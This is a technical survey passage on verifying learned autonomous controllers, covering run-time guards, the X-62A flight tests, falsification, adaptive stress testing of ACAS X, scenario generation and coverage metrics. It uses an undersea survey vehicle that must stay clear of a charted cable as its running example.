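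Mixed testing makes some dangerous tests safe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation behind a lead aircraft. The lead can be a real aircraft, a person in a simulator on the ground or a computer simulation. With a simulated lead, the team pays to fly one aircraft instead of two, and the wingman cannot collide with the lead. Engineers could test the survey vehicle similarly by drawing a cable on its chart across an empty stretch of seabed. Because the rule is based on distance to the charted line, this would still test the rule, and a violation would damage nothing. At sea, the oracle could take the vehicle's position from acoustic receivers on the seabed.

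Frederick (2025), in *AI and ML Methods in Verification and Validation*, describes a *digital twin* as a virtual representation that takes in real-time data from the thing it represents. He expects twins to lower costs but offers no measurements. Twins suit aircraft better than undersea vehicles, which can send very little data through water. Engineers would have to recover the survey vehicle before updating its twin. They might then find in the logs that a worn thruster has widened the vehicle's turns. They could put the wider turn into the model and repeat the cable scenarios before the next mission.

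Experts usually decide by hand which test runs on which bench, but scenario-based testing produces too many tests for this to be practical. Steimle and his co-authors cite a calculation that gave 10³¹ possible test cases for one set of driving scenarios, which a reduction method cut to 1.2 × 10⁸. They advise caution about such figures because they rest on many assumptions. Even so, at one minute per test, one computer would take about 230 years to run the reduced set.

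Their own method describes each configuration by the elements it provides and matches test cases to configurations that give sufficiently valid results efficiently. The type of bench is too coarse a guide, because a single software bench may offer both a simple model of a car's motion and a slower, more accurate one. The simple model may be good enough for some test cases but not others. The method still relies on experts to judge this, and proving a simulator's accuracy is a large problem in itself. The robustness value can help with the choice. If the simple model may be wrong by 10 m, a run with a margin of 200 m can still use it, but a run with a margin of 5 m needs a more accurate model because the error could reverse the verdict.

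### Keeping prohibitions in force through updates

In their Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Fasano and Silva examine who should maintain such rules and tests as a system changes. They argue that US defence procurement assumes a finished product. Officials freeze the requirements and software at set milestones, then test and approve the system. This process does not suit a learned planner, whose behaviour may change with each retraining. Programmes underestimate the recurring work of managing data and of retraining, securing and revalidating the software, and many stall between prototype and use in the fleet. The military has published principles for responsible AI but gives programme managers no procedure for turning them into requirements and tests. Engineers, testers and maintainers share responsibility for the limits on a system's behaviour, so nobody is clearly in charge of them. These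 problems matter more under water, where operators can seldom intervene.

The thesis proposes putting the record of each negative requirement under the same change control as any other requirement. The record lists the hazard, the tests and the component that enforces the prohibition. Its wording must not depend on one supplier's code, so that it still applies after a change of contractor. Programme managers would review these records at milestones, alongside cost and schedule.

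Fasano and Silva enforce the prohibitions with a guard component they call a *sidecar*, which monitors the mission software's decisions and blocks any that would break a rule. The sidecar and the mission software run in separate containers, which are self-contained software packages. They recommend giving the sidecar to a different contractor, or at least making it a separate item in the contract. A company that earns its money from fast surveys could not then loosen the 500 m limit. The separation also lets engineers retrain the planner often while the prohibitions stay fixed.

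Every change to the mission software would trigger new tests against all the prohibitions, which could be expensive. According to *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), armed forces buy hardware over decades, while the AI models it carries may need to change within days or hours. A team that retrains its planner daily would need five computers to repeat the thousand simulated surveys before the next version arrives. Both the planner's and the sidecar's tests need repeating even if only the planner has changed, because a new planner may approach the cable faster or turn more sharply than any planner the sidecar has been tested with.

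Fasano and Silva's thesis is conceptual. They did not build a sidecar, test any system, or measure costs or reductions in risk. They apply the framework to an imaginary programme for a long-endurance vehicle that maps the seabed and listens for sounds, and they state that nobody has validated the framework on a real programme. The proposals about records and ownership are sensible even without such evidence, since they mostly extend existing practice. But the claim that a sidecar will keep a vehicle within its limits, whatever the mission software does, is technical and needs tests.

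### Testing the planner and the guard separately

When a vehicle with a guard completes a run without breaking the rule, either the planner obeyed the rule or the guard stopped the planner from breaking it. These are separate claims, and each needs its own test.

To test the planner, engineers should disconnect the guard or let it record without acting. An active guard may hide the fault in a planner that heads for the cable on every mission. Disconnecting the guard is harmless in simulation, and letting it record can also work in flight. Hobbs and her co-authors describe a 2015 flight-test project, Have Raider, in which the automatic collision-avoidance system only logged when it would have intervened, while a human safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions.

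A good planner is little use for testing the guard because it gives no commands that the guard needs to block. Engineers can replace it with a program that steers toward the cable from many directions and at many speeds. They should also run ordinary surveys and count how often the guard intervenes unnecessarily, because a guard that blocks every command would pass every test in which the program steers toward the cable.

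Suppose the planner alone breaks the rule in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the guard fails to stop a hostile planner at the same rate. Multiplying the two rates gives one violation in 10,000 runs, which is correct only if the two failures have unrelated causes. If the planner and the guard share a position estimate, an error in it can make both fail in the same run.

In the test with the slow speed reading, the planner passed the cable at an estimated 540 m. Engineers could add a guard that turns the vehicle away at 520 m, which leaves 20 m for the turn. If the guard uses the same navigation software, it also receives the 540 m estimate and does nothing, and the vehicle still passes at an actual distance of 480 m. This happens even though the planner and the guard both work as their engineers intended. If wrong position estimates cause all ten of the planner's violations, the guard may miss every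 one, leaving the violation rate at one in 100.

The hostile-planner test would not reveal this weakness if the simulated navigation were perfect, because the guard would turn the vehicle away at 520 m every time. Engineers need to inject faults into everything that the planner and the guard share, including the chart. If an update deletes the cable from a shared chart, neither component can steer the vehicle away from it.

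One remedy is to give the guard its own source of position, such as acoustic beacons, which adds cost and equipment. The other is to widen the margin. To allow for an error of 60 m, the guard would have to act at an estimated distance of 580 m. The planner's normal routes come as close as 540 m, so it would have to plan longer ones or the guard would constantly intervene.

Hobbs and her co-authors specify a guard that is completely independent of the main controller, and they look for common causes of failure in their hazard analysis. Fasano and Silva define independence more loosely, as separate organisations, contracts or authority, and say explicitly that it need not mean a separate physical system. A sidecar could therefore meet their definition and still fail along with the planner. However, they want simulations of the sidecar to include uncertain navigation and degraded sensors. Those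 simulations could expose such a shared failure, provided the faults reach both components and the oracle has the true position.

### The X-62A flight-test programme

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental flight software. It is one of the few cases where engineers have tested AI pilots trained by machine learning, along with a guard, in simulation and then in flight.

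The US defence research agency DARPA ran the first part of this work under its Air Combat Evolution programme. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that AI pilots went from simulated dogfights to controlling the real aircraft in less than three years, with the first flights in December 2022. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that teams using the X-62A work through software-in-the-loop and then hardware-in-the-loop simulation before they fly, and that the aircraft is too costly and slow for large-scale testing. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The team began with defensive manoeuvres against crewed F-16s. It later flew nose-to-nose passes in which, according to Edwards Air Force Base, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other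 at 1,200 miles per hour.

The aircraft carries a human safety pilot, and its built-in *safety trips* switch off the experimental software if the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions. Hobbs and her co-authors explain that this range is smaller than the F-16's own, which leaves the pilot room to recover. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the trips allowed the team to update an AI pilot from flight data and fly the new version within hours. This supports Fasano and Silva's idea that fixed outer limits make rapid updates easier, although here the safety pilot provided additional protection.

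Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, so the early flights are only weak evidence about the final version. The Air Force says the dogfights proved that non-deterministic AI can be used safely in aerospace. They proved this for AI with safety trips and a pilot watching, not for the AI alone.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) also tested a separate guard, which supervised a neural-network pilot in a detailed X-62A simulation built from flight-test data. The guard was designed using a much simpler model of how an aircraft moves, but it still steered the simulated jet clear of another aircraft.

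The flight tests came in September 2024, with a guard called Guardrails. A guard cannot wait until the aircraft reaches a limit, because a fast jet needs room to turn. As Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, explain, Guardrails therefore keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. It calculates h, the smallest margin along the predicted path, taking into account whether the turn would be completed. This is like a robustness value for a manoeuvre that has not happened yet. The guard then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

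command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0, and λ = 1 for h < 0.

The constant β sets how early the guard begins to take over. If engineers measured h in metres and chose β = 0.01, the backup would make up less than 1% of the command at a margin of 500 m, 37% at 100 m and all of it at zero. The pilot would notice almost nothing until the aircraft neared a limit, where the backup would gradually take over. This rule provably keeps the aircraft within its limits, provided that the aircraft behaves like the model.

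The team flew 14 test points in five flights. A human pilot acted as the hostile planner and tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and position. In the altitude test, he tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them.

In the acceleration test, the limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the measured load went past them by fractions of a g. In the guard's model, limiting the command is enough to limit the load, but the real aircraft responded with a delay and overshot. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, which is reasonable if a limit has some tolerance, but the overshoot violates a strict rule that the load must never exceed 4 g. To enforce such a rule, engineers would have to set the guard's limit below 4 g, and this flight provides data for choosing how far below.

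The tests are good evidence that the guard can stop a human pilot who is trying to break a rule, but weaker evidence that it can stop an AI pilot, which might send commands that no human would. The guard received the aircraft's state through the existing control system, and the test points combined different limits without corrupting that information. The tests therefore did not cover the problem of a shared false position.

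For most earlier flights, the team simplified the AI's task by simulating some of its inputs. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that a target may exist only as a data file, so that engineers can study one problem at a time. In April 2026 the team replaced the simulated target with a real T-38 jet, which the AI tracked through an infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, after three months of integration and ground testing. That figure counts how often the AI did something it was required to do, which was to reach its target. A parallel test series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, dealt with what the AI must not do. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the series put another company's AI agent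 on the aircraft and tested improved safety rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. The announcement does not say how often the agent approached those limits or the rules had to stop it.

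## Writing scenarios and searching for those that break a rule

The Guardrails team flew 14 test points, few enough for people to plan each one. A simulator can run thousands of scenarios a day, so engineers need to write scenarios in a form a computer can vary and need a way to choose which variations to run.

### From a sentence to fixed values

Bartocci and colleagues add a fourth level of description to the functional, logical and concrete scenarios of the car and the bicycle. Their *abstract scenario* comes between the functional and the logical one. It states formally which relations must hold between the objects in the scene, but it does not yet list parameters and ranges. For the survey vehicle, the four levels might read:

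| Level | The cable scenario |
|---|---|
| Functional | The vehicle approaches the cable in a current while its position estimate drifts and its sonar briefly loses the seabed. |
| Abstract | The vehicle starts outside the 500 m zone, and the shortest route to its next survey area crosses the zone. The current flows towards the cable. The sonar dropout ends before the closest approach. |
| Logical | Approach of 6 km; current of 0 to 0.8 m/s; drift of 0 to 0.5% of the distance travelled; dropout of 0 to 60 s |
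| Concrete | Approach of 6 km; current of 0.4 m/s; drift of 0.5%; dropout of 60 s |

Each range needs a reason. The range for the dropout ends at 60 seconds because a vehicle that has had no echo for that long must turn away from the cable. The limit for the current might come from tide records, and the limit for drift from the navigation system's data sheet. A search within these ranges cannot show what would happen in a current of 1.2 m/s, so if a range is too narrow, every later step will miss the violations outside it. With steps of 0.1 m/s for the current, 0.1% for drift and 10 seconds for the dropout, the logical scenario contains 9 × 6 × 7 = 378 concrete scenarios.

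Engineers can also forget a parameter altogether. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme that sorts the parameters of a road scenario into five layers: the road, the signs and traffic lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and the weather and light. For an underwater vehicle, the layers might be the seabed, the charted cables, a buoy moored for a week, other vessels, and the currents. Drift and sonar dropout are faults in the vehicle and fit none of these layers, so a tester who relied on the scheme alone would miss both.

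### Scenario languages and RoadLogic

The standards body ASAM publishes two very different scenario languages. In OpenSCENARIO XML, engineers list each movement and what triggers it. A simulator can run this directly, but engineers have to write every variant. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, they state only the conditions at the start and end of each phase. In the overtaking scenario, for example, they leave open how fast the cars drive and when the rear car changes lanes, so many different runs fit the description. Scenic, a third language, is probabilistic. A description covers a range of scenes, and each run draws one at random. A Scenic-style description of the cable scenario could make weak currents come up more often than strong ones.

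A simulator cannot run an OpenSCENARIO DSL description until something has worked out movements that fit it. RoadLogic, the tool with which Bartocci and colleagues discard runs that do not match their description, also works out these movements. It has five steps:

1. It converts the description into a state machine. Each move from one phase to the next has a condition, such as "the first car is in the lane to the left of the second".
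2. A logic solver looks for a plan that meets the conditions in order. It treats the road as a grid of cells, each a metre long and a lane wide, and moves the cars in fixed time steps. Built-in rules forbid collisions and two lane changes in a row.
3. A motion planner turns the plan into paths that real cars could drive.
4. The simulator runs the scenario.
5. A monitor built from the same state machine checks the run.

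The team generated ten runs from each of seven descriptions. All 70 matched their descriptions, and most were generated within minutes, but the runs from each description were nearly identical because the solver typically makes a new plan by changing the last step of the previous one. The team then generated 50 runs per description, drawing distances and other parameters at random before each plan. These runs varied far more, but some did not match their description and others ran out of time, especially when the description required the slower car to keep its lane during the overtaking.

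One run met every condition for overtaking but wasn't what the engineers meant. The rear car moved left and pulled ahead, and then the other car changed lanes to follow it. The fix was to add a condition that the other car must stay in its lane. A monitor can't catch this kind of mistake because it checks runs against the same faulty description, so somebody has to watch a sample of the runs.

### Where scenarios come from

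Expert hazard analysis often supplies scenarios along with the rule itself. It leaves out scenarios the experts did not imagine, and it can also produce too many. Hodge and colleagues note that STPA can generate many scenarios, only a small portion of which are rare or extreme. Turning the experts' sentences into simulator code is slow, and Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) used a language model to do it in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*. Of 200 generated scenarios, 94.2% had correct syntax and 91.5% matched the description, so about 17 may have tested something other than what the experts asked for. The model only translated the experts' descriptions and did not add scenarios they had missed.

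Recordings from real operation show which conditions occur and in what combinations, but Chandra Shekar and Arab point out that high-risk situations are very rare in them. If the survey vehicle's sonar has never dropped out near a cable, no scenario taken from its logs will include that combination. Zhong and colleagues warn that a simulation replayed from data quickly becomes unrealistic once the tested car departs from the recorded path, because the other cars do not react to the change.

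Accident reports contain combinations of conditions that caused harm. They leave out near misses, and most describe human drivers, who don't make some of the mistakes an autonomous system can, such as perceiving two stopped cars as one. For a new kind of undersea vehicle, there may be no reports.

Language models can write scenarios without local records, drawing on general knowledge of what makes a task hard. Their omissions are less obvious, and the best evidence about them among these sources comes from an experiment at the University of York.

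### The York study of language-model scenarios

Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot in a circular room. It had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles, and it sensed its surroundings with seven laser beams. The robot had learned to navigate by trial and error in 15 million random training scenarios.

Two language models, small enough to run on a laptop, wrote the test scenarios. The first proposed positions for up to 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the second criticised the proposal, and the first revised it. The robot then attempted the scenario 50 times, because its behaviour varies between attempts. If the robot succeeded 45 times or fewer, collided more than 24 times, or reached less than three-quarters of the tiles on average, the program prompted the models for similar scenarios. Otherwise, it prompted them for one unlike the recent ones.

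The comparison used two random generators, one placing 1 to 10 obstacles and the other 5 to 10. Each of the three methods produced 512 scenarios, and the robot attempted each scenario 50 times, for a total of 25,600 attempts per method. The robot failed and collided more often in the language models' scenarios than in either random set. In one of the language models' scenarios, a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point led to 144 collisions in 50 attempts. A revised version reduced the collisions to 89, but the number of attempts that ran out of time rose from 2 to 15.

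The language models covered less of the space. They usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and tended to place obstacles on the eight main compass directions, in circles, lines and arcs. The high counts weaken the comparison, because a crowded room is harder whatever the arrangement. The study had no random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, so it can't separate the effect of placement from that of crowding.

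Some scenarios also exceeded the limit of 10 obstacles set in the instructions. When the researchers removed the description of the robot from the instructions, the model placed obstacles on the robot's starting point. An ordinary program can check such limits before each run, and the researchers recommend doing this for the number of obstacles.

The models' descriptions were a poor guide to difficulty. In the paper's example of an easy scenario, the description had obstacles "in strategic positions to block the most direct routes", but the robot completed it without a collision. Requests for variations on a hard scenario occasionally produced an easy one. Every obstacle stood still, so the study did not test moving hazards. Hodge and colleagues recommend random generation for breadth, adding language models for difficult cases, and their results support this.

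### Falsification

The York program decided what to try next from counts of failures. *Falsification* uses the robustness value, the margin by which a run kept or broke the rule, and so it can learn from runs that passed. It is a loop:

1. Choose a value for each parameter.
2. Simulate the concrete scenario.
3. Compute the robustness value.
4. If the value is negative, report a violation. If not, use the results so far to choose parameters that may lower it, and return to step 2.

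Suppose the survey vehicle plans to pass the cable at 540 m by its own estimate. Drift of 0.5% over the 6 km approach brings it 30 m closer than it estimates. During a dropout the vehicle cannot measure its speed over the seabed, so a current of 0.4 m/s carries it another 24 m closer in 60 seconds without its software registering the movement. As a precaution, the planner adds 50 m to its distance whenever it has measured a current above 0.5 m/s. A search might then go as follows:

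| Run | Current | Drift | Dropout | Closest approach | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m/s | 0.1% | 20 s | 530 m | +30 |
| 2 | 0.8 m/s | 0.5% | 60 s | 512 m | +12 |
| 3 | 0.6 m/s | 0.5% | 60 s | 524 m | +24 |
| 4 | 0.4 m/s | 0.5% | 60 s | 486 m | −14 |

Run 2 sets everything to its maximum, and the vehicle passes because the planner adds its precautionary 50 m. An engineer who tested only this "worst case" would miss the problem. In run 3 the current is weaker and the margin grows. A search that accepted only smaller margins would go back to 0.8 m/s and stay there. Run 4 weakens the current further, below the speed at which the precaution applies, and the vehicle breaks the rule. A fifth run at 0.5 m/s would give a distance of 480 m, the closest approach in the logical scenario.

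Of the 378 concrete scenarios, 22 break the rule. A tester picking scenarios at random would need about 17 runs on average to find one. The tester could run all 378 overnight, but running every scenario soon becomes impossible as more parameters are added.

### Ways of choosing the next run

Random sampling doesn't use earlier results to choose new scenarios. It is easy to set up and can't get stuck in one part of the search space. Other methods are worth the extra effort only if they outperform it.

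*Simulated annealing* changes one scenario a little at a time. It sometimes accepts a worse result, but less often as the search goes on, so it could move from run 2 to run 3 to run 4. *Evolutionary search* keeps a population of scenarios. It discards those with large margins, combines the rest (taking the current from one and the dropout from another) and adds small random changes. Hodge and colleagues complain that these methods need extensive configuration.

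*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the margins seen so far. The model predicts the margin of each untried scenario and how uncertain that prediction is. The search then picks a scenario that looks likely to fail or whose prediction is very uncertain. The extra calculation is worthwhile when each simulation takes minutes or hours. A useful model becomes harder to fit as the number of parameters grows.

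None of these methods needs access to the system's internals, as *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) points out. A tester can therefore use them on a learned planner or on software supplied without source code.

An annual competition called ARCH-COMP compares falsification tools on shared problems. Each tool searches ten times for a violation of each rule, with up to 1,500 simulations per search. One rule says that a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The search controls the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three. To break the rule, the car needs nearly full throttle throughout and hardly any braking. Random sampling found no such combination in its ten searches. The best tool of 2025, which builds a simplified model of the car and searches that, needed 4.8 simulations on average to find a violation.

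In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) used a language model to choose the next run. In all ten searches, the first run it chose broke the speed rule. The names of the controls explain most of this success. A smaller model that saw only numbered inputs and margins needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten searches. After the researchers told it the rule and which inputs were throttle and brake, it needed an average of 1.4 simulations.

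Across 21 rules, the language model matched or beat the best 2025 tool on 14. It found no violations of four rules that the best tool broke every time, although the researchers limited it to 100 simulations per search. Two of the four concern the car's gear, which changes in whole steps, so the margin stays flat and can't guide the search. On a rule about a neural-network controller, the language model succeeded in one search out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten. It makes sense to run more than one kind of search, since different kinds fail on different problems.

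### Adaptive stress testing and ACAS X

The scenario with the lowest margin may need conditions that hardly ever occur together. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to aircraft, where a simulated encounter scores

score = B + Σ ln p(xₜ) if the aircraft nearly collide, and −d + Σ ln p(xₜ) if they do not.

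B is a fixed bonus, d is the distance at closest approach, and p(xₜ) is the likelihood of the chance event at step t, such as a pilot beginning a turn. The −d term steers the search towards closer passes, and the sum penalises a chain of unlikely events.

In the cable example, suppose a current of 0.5 m/s flows on one day in 100 and a current of 0.4 m/s on one day in 20, with the same drift and dropout. Ordinary falsification ranks the stronger current first because the vehicle breaks the rule by 20 m rather than 14 m. Adaptive stress testing gives both the same bonus but also adds the logarithm of each current's probability. This is about −4.6 for the stronger current, ln(1/100), and −3.0 for the weaker one, ln(1/20), so the weaker current ranks first. That ranking is more useful to somebody deciding what to repair.

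Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The rule was that two aircraft must not come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The team received ACAS X as a compiled program and could not see inside it. The simulator was also complicated, so the search chose seeds for its random number generators instead of setting each manoeuvre directly (*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, 2020). The search built a tree of possible encounters step by step, returning most often to branches that had scored well.

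The team started from encounters that were already likely to end badly. Searches of 100 two-aircraft encounters found 18 near-collisions, and searches of 100 three-aircraft encounters found 25. In several of the two-aircraft near-collisions, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft up towards the other. In some of the three-aircraft cases, all three received conflicting messages from the others and then the same instruction, so they closed in without gaining vertical separation. The developers knew of this fault and were working on it.

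Other near-collisions required manoeuvres that pilots rarely make, such as a sudden dive towards an aircraft about to pass below. The search is only as realistic as its model of what is likely. According to the paper, the model made such dives too likely because it left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots beforehand. It also assumed perfect sensors, so these searches could not find failures caused by bad readings. In the cable example, a model without sonar dropouts would likewise miss the failures they cause.

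The team also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. A collision that TCAS avoided was probably avoidable, which helps answer the objection that no system could have prevented it. This is not proof, because the simulated pilots may act differently once the two systems give different instructions. The team also ran the reverse search, for encounters in which only TCAS failed. Each search covered 2,700 encounters. They found 28 near-collisions with ACAS X alone, from only 10 starting situations, and 39 with TCAS alone, from 22. These counts are search results rather than accident rates, but they agree with other studies in which ACAS X was safer.

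Those searches used 1,000 to 3,000 iterations per encounter. In the 2025 competition, the best tool needed fewer than ten simulations on average to find a violation for 15 of the 21 rules. The competition's models are much simpler than an airspace with pilots, so the figures do not measure progress directly, but a failure to find violations with a tool from before 2025 is now weaker evidence that there are none. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to maritime systems rather than aircraft.

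### Collisions that other drivers cause

Searches for collisions in traffic often succeed simply by making another car ram the tested one. *DYNNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which a search produced 1,109 violations in 240 hours, all caused by other vehicles. Many tools fix the other cars' movements before the run begins, so one of those cars may drive into the back of a tested car that has stopped.

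In DynNPC, the other cars choose their manoeuvres during the run, in response to the tested car. They must obey traffic lights, signal before changing lanes, and by default keep at least 30 m away when they brake or change lanes in front of the tested car. An evolutionary search chooses the starting positions, traffic lights and weather. The 2026 version of the paper compares DynNPC with four earlier tools in tests of Apollo 8.0, Baidu's self-driving software. The results below are averages of five 12-hour runs on a straight road. In the row "DynNPC, random starts", random choice replaces the evolutionary search.

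| Method | Scenarios run | Violations | Caused by the tested car | Distinct patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 665.8 | 245.8 | 36.6 | 4.8 |
| AutoFuzz | 893.4 | 160.6 | 27.6 | 3.0 |
| CRISCO | 913.6 | 138.4 | 67.4 | 6.6 |
| BehAVExplor | 645.4 | 101.8 | 75.8 | 10.2 |
| DynNPC, random starts | 910.8 | 112.0 | 88.7 | 5.8 |
| DynNPC | 770.6 | 190.2 | 153.4 | 11.8 |

AV-Fuzzer reported the most violations, but the tested car had caused fewer than one in six of them, compared with four in five for DynNPC. The version of DynNPC with random starts reached nearly the same share, so most of that improvement comes from cars that react. The evolutionary search roughly doubled the number of distinct patterns. DynNPC found slightly more patterns than BehAVExplor on the straight road, and its lead was larger at a crossroads, where it found 7.2 against 4.4.

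These figures depend on how Lu and colleagues assigned blame. They used a diagnosis tool based on a language model, a second tool that traces the causes of collisions, and manual checks. They accept that some unavoidable collisions remain, for example when a car cuts in just outside the 30 m limit and leaves the tested car too little time to brake.

Testers should not discard every violation that somebody else caused. Zhong and colleagues argue that to be safer than human drivers, a system must also avoid accidents that others cause, when it can. In the cable example, who caused the violation matters even less. If a current faster than the vehicle's top speed sweeps it into the zone, the vehicle has still broken the rule, even though no planner could have prevented it. The operators should exclude such currents from the vehicle's operational design domain, but they will know to do so only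 if the testers keep the result.

### Many copies of one failure

On the straight road, Apollo caused 13 violations for every distinct pattern. Lu and colleagues put two violations in the same pattern if they were of the same type, involved the same number of other cars doing similar things, and exposed the same faulty part of the software. Across all runs on both roads, they found 20 patterns. In three of them, Apollo labelled a slowly turning car as one it could ignore and drove into the car's side. In another, it perceived two stopped cars as a single obstacle in the next lane and failed to stop for the one in its own lane.

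The 22 cable scenarios that break the rule also share one cause: the unnoticed position error exceeds the planner's 40 m reserve. All 22 would pass if the planner added its extra 50 m in every current. Reporting "22 violations" would make the vehicle look worse than reporting "one fault", and a second vehicle with three violations from three separate faults might need more repairs. Testers can also make the search avoid copies by rewarding scenarios that differ from the failures already found. Otherwise, the search may use its remaining runs on scenarios close to the first failure it finds.

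### When the search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the ACAS X search found no near-collision. Lee and colleagues say that either no near-collision was reachable from that starting point or the search missed it. Searches can miss even simple violations. In the competition, ten random searches of up to 1,500 simulations each found no violation of the speed rule, although full throttle with no braking breaks it at once.

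A search that finds no violation still provides some information. A search whose margins stopped falling at +200 m, even from many different starting points, is more reassuring than one that ran out of time at +3 m. Neither result gives a probability of violation in service, because a directed search deliberately visits conditions out of proportion to how often they occur.

Testers can check how good their search is by planting a known fault and seeing whether the search finds it. For the cable, they could restore the old fault in which the sonar reads speed 1% low, hide it from whoever runs the search, and repeat the search with the same budget. If the search misses this fault, which brings the vehicle to 480 m, its earlier failure to find a violation is weak evidence that none exists. If it finds the fault within a few dozen runs, the earlier result is stronger evidence against faults of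 that kind, within the ranges the engineers wrote down.

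## Measuring how much of the scenario space has been tested

A search that finds no violation is evidence only about scenarios similar to those it tested. Engineers therefore measure *scenario coverage*, which is how much of the relevant scenario space the tests have exercised. Practical measures count something coarser than individual concrete scenarios, because for most systems the share of concrete scenarios that have run stays close to zero. For example, if a logical scenario has eight parameters and engineers try five values of each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. At one minute per run, a single computer would need about nine months to finish them.

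### Covering every pair of values

*Combinatorial testing* requires only that every pair of values appears in at least one test. Eight parameters with five values each form 28 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 28 × 25 = 700 pairs of values to cover. A single test sets all eight parameters and therefore covers 28 of the 700. At least 25 tests are necessary, and in practice engineers need a few dozen because some pairs inevitably appear more than once. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *combinatorial coverage* as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a set of tests. The definition also applies to larger groups of values. This example has 7,000 triples, and covering them all takes at least 125 tests.

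The method suits ordinary software because few software failures require many settings to coincide. According to research cited in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), testing all pairs of settings would detect about 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%. Testing all combinations of six was enough to detect every fault in the systems studied. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) points out that if a full pairwise set of tests passes, any remaining fault must involve three or more settings.

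The fault in the survey vehicle's planner is of this kind. A violation needs enough drift, a long sonar dropout and a moderate current at the same time. A test in still water can cover the pair "high drift, long dropout", and the vehicle passes it. The cable scenario has nine values for the current, six for drift and seven for the dropout, which makes 159 pairs, and 63 tests can cover them all. Testers could choose 63 such tests that the vehicle passes, although 22 of the 378 concrete scenarios break the rule. Combinatorial coverage would then be 100%, but the fault would remain undiscovered. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) therefore treats the method as a supplement to others, such as random sampling, and uses falsification for parameters that vary continuously.

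Continuous parameters cause a second problem, because engineers must first divide them into a few categories. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (2021) uses the term "believed equivalence" for the assumption that one test represents every case in its category. Suppose engineers class all currents of 0.4 m/s or more as "strong" and test only 0.8 m/s, which seems to be the worst case. The vehicle passes, so they wrongly conclude that it would also pass at 0.4 m/s, where it comes within 486 m of the cable.

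### Covering the operational design domain

Pairs of values are a measure of how thoroughly engineers have tested one logical scenario. *ODD coverage* is about whether they have the right scenarios in the first place, given the conditions in which the system will operate. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, measure it for scenarios taken from recorded traffic. They use a list of scenario categories, such as "another car cuts in", and a list of tags, such as "truck present". Each tag should occur at least n times in each category:

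coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios in category C with tag L, and the sum runs over all tags and categories. Taking the minimum prevents a thousand scenarios of one kind from making up for the absence of another.

De Gelder and his co-authors applied this to drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in 10 categories and used 18 tags. Coverage was 100%, even when they required at least ten scenarios for every tag in every category. However, only about 75% of the recorded moments belonged to any of the ten categories. In the rest, there was no other vehicle, or none was doing anything the categories describe. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise this share to 100% without any more driving. The 18 tags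 also describe only the surrounding vehicles, so a set of recordings could cover every tag without including any rain.

A score that averages several dimensions can also be high when one of them is rated very low. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates methods of generating scenarios on six equally weighted dimensions, each from 0.10 to 1.00. A method with the lowest rating for pedestrians and cyclists and the highest for everything else would score 85 out of 100.

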